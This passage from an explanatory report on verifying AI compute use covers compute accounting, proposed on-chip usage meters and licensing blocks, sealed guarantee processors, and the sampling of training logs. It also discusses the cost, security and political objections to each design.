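The trusted computers are another obstacle. The operator would have to load its code, data and models onto them without risking a leak, and the verifier would need to know that nobody had tampered with the results. Scher and Thiergart call this shared infrastructure "a tall order". The operator would also have to keep its users' prompts until the verifier had chosen its sample. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would cost about 0.01 percent as much as the computing, but the prompts may contain medical or government secrets. The operator could limit the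 risk by keeping the prompts for only a few days.

### Work that isn't AI

Companies and universities also use AI chips for weather models, physics simulations and drug design. These jobs use up hours in the balance without producing AI operations. Kimpson's detector was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time while the chip did non-AI work. The alarms were correct because the work was undeclared, but an alarm shows only that a chip did something other than its declared work.

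The verifier should credit the declared simulation with the hours it took, after checking that the job is real. If the verifier instead treated the simulation's operations like training operations, they would account for only about a sixth of those hours, even at full speed, because an H100 does at most 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, compared with about 400 trillion in a well-run 16-bit training job.

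Baker and colleagues suggest doing that check much as they would for AI work. The verifier could re-run a simulation between two saved states, or a random sample of the molecules in a drug search. It could also classify the job from its code or the way it moves data, or inspect it openly if nothing in it is secret. Alternatively, an agreement could require operators to move such work to chips that aren't built for AI. That would simplify the accounting, but a university that had bought H100s for both purposes would need a second set of machines.

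### When the sums don't add up

An honest operator can fail the balance if its training code is inefficient. If the invented site reached an MFU of only 27 percent, the declared $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations would account for nearly all 12.6 million hours. A verifier that assumed 40 percent would still find a third of the hours unexplained, the same result as if the operator had trained at 40 percent and hidden what it did with the remaining hours.

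Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume the best MFU that operators achieve in practice, not a theoretical maximum, and help the operator reach that MFU. Faster code would save the operator money, so the help might make it more willing to accept strict accounting. But the help would also pass engineering knowledge to a company or country that may be a rival. The operator could pay for it, which would make the transfer easier to accept.

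If hours are still unexplained, the verifier should start by asking about them. Arms control agreements often have a standing commission where the parties can clear up such questions before anyone makes an accusation. If the answers don't help, the verifier can take more samples at the site, interview staff or ask to see more of the code. In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would also let the verifier demand that the operator switch off the chips during the investigation. A shutdown could cost an innocent company a great deal, so it makes sense only if the unexplained hours are enough for a serious violation.

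At the hypothetical site, asking the operator might be enough to explain the gap. At an assumed 40 percent MFU, the 4.2 million unexplained hours are close to the AMD chips' 4.0 million active hours. The operator might reply that those chips were serving a chatbot and that it had declared only its training. If the logs and a sample of re-run prompts support this, about 150,000 hours remain unexplained, enough for about 2 percent of a $10^{25}$ run. If the assumed MFU is 55 percent instead, the Nvidia chips would still have 2.4 million unexplained hours, enough for about half of such a run.

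## What a usage meter on the chip would have to add

A trustworthy operation counter on every chip would remove the two weakest steps in compute accounting, guessing the MFU and inferring arithmetic from electricity. If counters at the invented site confirmed the verifier's estimate of $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations from electricity use, the operator and verifier could disagree only about how many of those operations were repeats. Even if none were, the unexplained part would be too small for a hidden training run at the EU's threshold.

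### From a signed reply to a signed reading

A timed location check already has three of the parts a meter needs: a secret key in the chip, a freshly signed message and a trusted server. To report usage, the chip would add the value of a counter to the message before signing it. That change is easy, but it is much harder to make sure the number is true and to add up the numbers from thousands of chips.

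| Requirement | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A counter that nobody can reset | The operator sets it to zero before the verifier reads it |
| A defined unit | Two chips report the same number for different amounts of work |
| A time interval | The verifier can't separate this month's work from last year's |
| Trusted firmware | A modified program signs any number the operator likes |
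| Detection of gaps | The chip works while the counter is off |
| A sum that counts nothing twice | Shared or inherited work inflates the total |
| A link to the workload that keeps it secret | The verifier knows the amount but can't match it to declared jobs |

A meter would have to count in large units, such as trillions of operations, because an H100 at its 8-bit peak would overflow a 64-bit counter of single operations in about 2.6 hours. The total also has to survive a power cut, so the chip must regularly copy it to memory that keeps its contents without electricity. If the chip did this every 15 minutes and took five minutes to restart, an operator who cut the power just before each copy could hide nearly 15 minutes of work in every 20. The chip could remove this incentive by adding 15 minutes of peak work to its total at each start. For an honest operator who restarted once a month,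 this would overstate usage by about 0.03 percent of the month's capacity.

The meter should probably count operations separately for each number format. Rules differ in how they weight 4-bit operations relative to 16-bit ones, and the verifier could apply the right weights afterwards.

The verifier can time the readings with its own clock. It sends an unpredictable number, and the chip signs that number together with the count, so the reading must have been taken between the request and the reply. Subtracting one reading from the next gives the work done between them.

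If the counter keeps running whether or not anyone reads it, a chip that misses a week of readings can still report its full total when it returns. A chip that never returns is a bigger problem, because the verifier has to assume it ran at full speed the whole time. If 190 H100s at the invented site stopped reporting at the start of the month, they could have performed up to $4.9 \times 10^{23}$ 16-bit operations by the end of it, about 5 percent of a $10^{25}$-operation run.

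Chips are easy to count if each has one identity, but the work behind a model can be counted more than once. Suppose 1,000 chips each load a model that took $10^{24}$ operations to train, and each adds another $10^{21}$. If every chip reported all the work behind its copy, the sum would be about $10^{27}$, while the true total is $2 \times 10^{24}$. The records therefore have to separate inherited work from new work so that the inherited part is counted only once.

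To link the count to a job, the chip could sign the count together with a hash of the job's program and model. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file and doesn't reveal its contents. If the verifier later picked that job for a re-run, the operator couldn't substitute a different one.

### Processors that already bill by use

Computer makers have built usage meters for commercial reasons. Intel (2022) documented On Demand, which let buyers of some Xeon server processors unlock extra features by paying either once or, under its "consumption model", according to use.

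An On Demand processor keeps a record called a meter certificate, which contains its inventory number, a running total of the time it has had power, and a separate total for each paid feature. By default, these 32-bit totals advance once a second, so they would take 136 years to overflow. On processors that support attestation, a server can request a signed hash of the stored certificate to check that nobody has altered it.

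That covers much of the list above. The certificate has an identity, a unit, a running total that only rises and a signature, and a verifier could look for gaps by comparing the power-on total with the calendar. But the totals measure time, as chip-hours do, and don't show how many operations the processor performed. Also, Intel only had to deter customers who wanted free features, while a treaty verifier might have to deter a government.

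On Demand's code repository was archived on 10 November 2025, and Intel no longer plans to support the project, according to TechSpot. This weakens a commercial argument for metered AI chips. According to Ansari, RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, compared its own licensing scheme to On Demand, which it considered commercially viable.

IBM still sells processor time by the minute. Customers with several Power servers can combine them into a pool with a base capacity, and IBM deducts the minutes used above that base from prepaid credits. *Power Enterprise Pools 2.0 delivers Shared Utility Capacity* (2026), a set of conference slides on the Power11 servers, describes a management console that counts these minutes. The count covers many machines, but it comes from management software and would be easier to falsify than a counter in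 the silicon. IBM's customers have a reason to accept metering, because it spares them from buying capacity they rarely need, but an operator under a compute limit would not have that reason.

### Adapting the counters on existing chips

The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic over its links and power use. RAND proposes adapting them and adding logic that compares a count with a maximum set in a licence.

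The H100 also has much of what it needs to sign a reading. Nvidia fuses keys into the chip during manufacturing, the chip checks the signature on its firmware at start-up, and it can issue signed reports about its state. A meter could add its counter readings to those reports.

This design is the cheapest because it needs the least new silicon, but it is also the easiest to cheat because software can access the counters. The H100's security features protect cloud customers from one another and from the cloud company's software, but they don't protect the chip from an owner who opens the server and tampers with the hardware.

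### Thousands of small blocks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads control over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each one guards a piece of logic that the chip can't do without, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. A block works rather like a prepaid electricity meter:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use, probably through the chip's owner.
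2. The authoriser returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops the logic it guards.

The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so an operator gains nothing by cutting the power.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures, and an H100 has 80 billion. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of the chip. The number of blocks is the main defence, because an attacker would have to disable most of them on every chip without damaging the logic they guard. The design is meant to stop a secret project with a budget of $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more.

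Ansari considers the transistor budget tight. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protecting a circuit against attackers who read its keys from its power draw or disturb its voltage takes extra space. There is probably room for some of that protection, since 10,000 blocks would take up only about 2 percent of the chip even if each were four times as large.

Petrie designed the blocks to switch chips off, but left a signed log of each block's activity for future work. Even without that log, the authoriser's record of licences would give an upper limit on use, because a chip can't do more than its licences allow. How close that limit is to actual use depends on the size of the licences. If every chip at the invented site received a daily licence for a full day at peak speed, the record would show only the installed capacity. With licences worth an hour at peak speed,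 it would overstate each chip's work by about an hour at that speed for every restart. Someone would also have to convert the units, since a block that guards a routing switch counts data transfers instead of arithmetic.

But small licences create a secrecy problem. Petrie estimates that each exchange includes roughly 10 kilobytes of random numbers, and acknowledges that operators may worry about leaks, especially from data centres with no outside connection. With hourly licences, the invented site's 19,000 chips would send out about 137 gigabytes of random-looking data a month. Someone who had tampered with the chips could hide the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier chatbot example in that data. Each exchange could also be larger than 10 kilobytes, because 10,000 blocks that each send a 128-bit number produce 160 kilobytes.

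A signed log would also remove one of the design's strengths. A block needs only the authoriser's public key to check a licence, so an attacker who scans the chip finds no secrets. The block would need a private key to sign readings, and anyone who extracted that key could forge them.

### A second processor in a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through this processor, so it can keep a count and sign it. One enclosure could also hold several AI chips.

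The guarantee processors in a cluster could combine their counts and publish only a general claim, such as that a model took fewer than $10^{25}$ operations to train. The verifier wouldn't learn the exact number or anything else about the model. If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, the device erases its signing key, and it can also ruin the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the same study, keeps the processor and the enclosure separate so that different parties could design and make them. Ideally, the processor would also have a reliable clock. The earlier *flex HEGs memo* (2024) has the tamper sensors protect that clock. Otherwise, an operator with a monthly allowance of operations could speed up the clock and get the next allowance early.

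One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of circuits spread across a chip, but a flaw in the guarantee processor would defeat the whole design. The guarantee processor would also have to inspect or encrypt the traffic between an H100 and neighbouring chips, which reaches 900 gigabytes per second, without slowing it. Ansari finds no published work on how much this would affect speed. Ansari suggests starting with adapted counters for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate, and using sealed enclosures where the verifier needs more assurance.

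### Logging the training and sampling the chips

A counter measures how much work a chip does, but the operator still has to show what the work was for. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in 2023. As Ansari describes it, firmware on each chip would periodically save a snapshot of the model's weights, hash it, and either store the hash or send it to a server the verifier trusts. Inspectors would then collect the logs of a sample of chips. For each logged hash, the operator would have to produce a transcript of the training run that led to it.

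Shavit thought that cryptographic proofs of a whole training run would take too much computation, and suggested that the two sides check transcripts on a neutral cluster that both trust. The scheme therefore depends on re-running samples, as compute accounting does, and on firmware that the operator can't replace.

Sampling makes the scheme affordable. Suppose a hidden run takes $H$ chip-hours in a fleet of $N$ chips, and inspectors check the logs of $n$ random chips every 720-hour month. If every log covers the whole month, the chance that inspectors pick at least one chip involved in the run by the time it ends is about

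$$P \approx 1 - e^{-nH/(720N)}$$

At 40 percent MFU, a hidden run of $10^{25}$ operations takes about 7 million H100-hours, and one of $10^{26}$ takes ten times as many. For a 95 percent chance of detection, inspectors would have to check this many chips a month:

| H100s in the fleet | Hidden run of $10^{25}$ operations | Hidden run of $10^{26}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 19,000 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 million | 615 | 62 |
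| 20 million | 6,150 | 615 |

Under the formula, the chance of escaping detection doesn't depend on the length of the run. An operator who spreads the run over a year instead of a month uses a twelfth as many chips each month but faces twelve rounds of inspection. The operator does gain time, because the inspectors may not find the run until it is nearly finished.

The calculation assumes that inspectors could detect the run from the log of any chip in it, and that the fleet list is complete. If an operator could pass off half of the logged hashes as declared work, inspectors would need to check twice as many chips.

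### How far along the designs are

Ansari sorts mechanisms for governing AI hardware into four classes: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D and speculative. On-chip metering is classed as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The sealed enclosure, the off-switch blocks and Shavit's training logs are in the same class. Location checks in software are near-term, and power meters are already usable for rough detection. In April 2026, Ansari reported that neither the blocks nor the guarantee processor had been fabricated or tested against physical attack. These ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, so they could miss private work by chip makers or intelligence agencies.

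In the most cited schedule, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If a firm started in January 2027, metering would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari worries that this may be too late. Governments can require changes to chips because so few companies make the most advanced ones, and Ansari thinks this leverage could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one.

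The four-year estimate might be too long. If every new chip had a meter and the capacity sold each quarter kept doubling about every nine months, then within three years of their launch, metered chips would make up over 90 percent of all capacity ever sold.

The remaining few percent would still matter. Makers had sold roughly 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026, and none of them has a meter of this kind. A hidden run of $10^{25}$ operations needs fewer than 10,000 of them, or about 0.02 percent, for a month. A regime that relied on meters alone would therefore have to account for the old chips until they wore out.

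### Objections to meters on the chip

Buyers may fear that a meter hides a backdoor. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. Nvidia replied in a blog post that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches and that building them in would help hackers. Nvidia cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in the 1990s that would have let its agencies decrypt calls. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could block the government's access and keep the encryption.

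A meter gives an attacker less to exploit than an off-switch, because it only has to accept a random number from outside, not obey commands. The buyer would still need evidence that the circuit does nothing else. Petrie suggests auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. If the maker had altered every chip in a batch, inspecting one would be enough to find the change, provided the inspectors recognised it. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design files as an open research problem.

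The verifier has the opposite worry, that the maker might help the operator cheat. An American verifier would have to trust readings from Huawei's chips, and a Chinese verifier would have to trust readings from Nvidia's. A maker that kept copies of the signing keys could forge any reading. Petrie and colleagues propose open-sourcing the whole design and letting all parties monitor the supply chain for the guarantee processors and enclosures. Governments that had agreed on a treaty might accept this, but a chip company has little reason to open its factory to a foreign rival's inspectors.

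Security against the owner is a separate matter. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker:

- Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting would mostly attack the software. Signed firmware and secure start-up can deal with them in principle.
- Well-funded private groups could also disturb a chip's voltage or read its keys from its power draw.
- Governments could edit individual circuits with an ion beam, but not on thousands of chips. Their more serious option is to insert a flaw at the factory that affects a whole production run.

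Ansari concludes that a meter has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for the first two groups and ensure that a government's tampering leaves traces inspectors can find, but doesn't have to be tamper-proof. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. This standard seems reasonable for large violations, since hiding a run of $10^{25}$ operations within a month means altering the meters on thousands of chips, any of which might end up in an inspector's sample.

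An hourly count from every chip would also reveal operators' secrets, such as when a company trains, how large its runs are and how efficiently its engineers use the hardware. A monthly total would reveal much less and would often be enough for compute accounting, though the verifier would want a separate total for each group of chips that can work together. The guarantee processors could calculate these totals among themselves. Petrie and colleagues reported in April 2025 that Nvidia's comparable feature for protecting data on its GPUs didn't yet cover jobs spanning several GPUs, although Nvidia had suggested that the next generation would.

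Chips already in use are the hardest case. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), Petrie argued that a firmware update might add licensing to existing chips within a year if they had firmware verification, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Public documents suggested that the H100 has all three. A meter needs the same features to protect the program that signs the readings and to store the total. Nvidia would have to write the update, and the owner would have to install it. An owner who wanted to hide work would refuse unless a rule or contract required them to install it. The H100 also remains open to physical attacks, though these might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

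### Devices outside the chip

A verifier could avoid some of these objections by measuring from outside the chip. Besides power meters, Baker and colleagues suggest network taps, which intercept the data that chips send one another. Taps can also be added to chips already sold, although the strongest kinds would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. The two sides could vet the devices together without asking a chip maker to reveal its designs.

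Neither device counts operations, so the verifier has to infer the number. In training, the chips exchange weight updates once per step, and a tap could count those steps. Suppose the invented site's 14,000 Nvidia chips took one step every ten seconds while active. In 30 days at 85 percent activity, the tap would record about 220,000 steps. If re-running one step took $5.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, the whole run would have used about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, which matches what the operator declared.

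A tap would miss work that needs no exchange, such as a small model running on a single server, and any extra arithmetic the chips did between exchanges. Baker and colleagues also list as an open problem how to establish from a cluster's traffic that it ran only the declared job. Power meters do register the extra work, but Kimpson and colleagues' worst case for the A100 left room for hidden work exceeding the chip's 16-bit peak. Using both devices would leave less room for hidden work, because an operator would have to keep the traffic and the power draw consistent with the same false account.

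Baker and colleagues think that on-chip features could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error. The external route also depends on the sealed servers and trusted clusters that compute accounting needs. The most readily available of the six approaches in their study are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which rely on people and need little new technology. But nobody knows how well these would work against a state that wanted to keep a secret.

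For the next several years, external meters, records and re-runs are probably more realistic, since the great majority of AI chips in use will have no built-in meter. A chip maker could still start modestly by including the existing operation counters in the chip's signed reports. A determined state could falsify them, but a cloud company that wanted to understate its use would have to do more than edit a log file.

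### Metering and switching off

Many proposals for on-chip meters also give someone the power to stop or slow the chip. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a licence unlocks a set number of operations or memory transfers. When the chip has used them up, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator gets another licence. RAND's version would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1 percent of its performance, which would reduce the invented site's capacity from 20,600 H100e to 206. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the sealed enclosure both to count operations and to limit them.

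Metering and licensing can use the same counter, but a failed meter leaves the verifier with a gap to investigate, while a failed licence system stops an honest operator's chips. Petrie considers several ways licensing could fail. A broken connection could keep licences from arriving, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the authoriser's keys would disable the chips permanently. An attacker who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences. Petrie's remedies include licences that last for days, backup keys in several places and a rule that several parties must sign together.

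The power to stop chips is the harder part to accept politically. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that lets one country, at present most likely the United States, turn off computers elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants but has no switch to shut them down. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would help, but nobody has worked out the details yet. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement. Negotiators who only want to measure compute could leave out the switch, because compute accounting doesn't need it.

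In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to write two sets of rules, one requiring chips to be trackable and the other preventing a chip from starting up without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act took up only the tracking. A start-up lock doesn't need a usage meter, because the chip only has to check whether it has permission, and a licensed chip could then run for as long as its owner liked.
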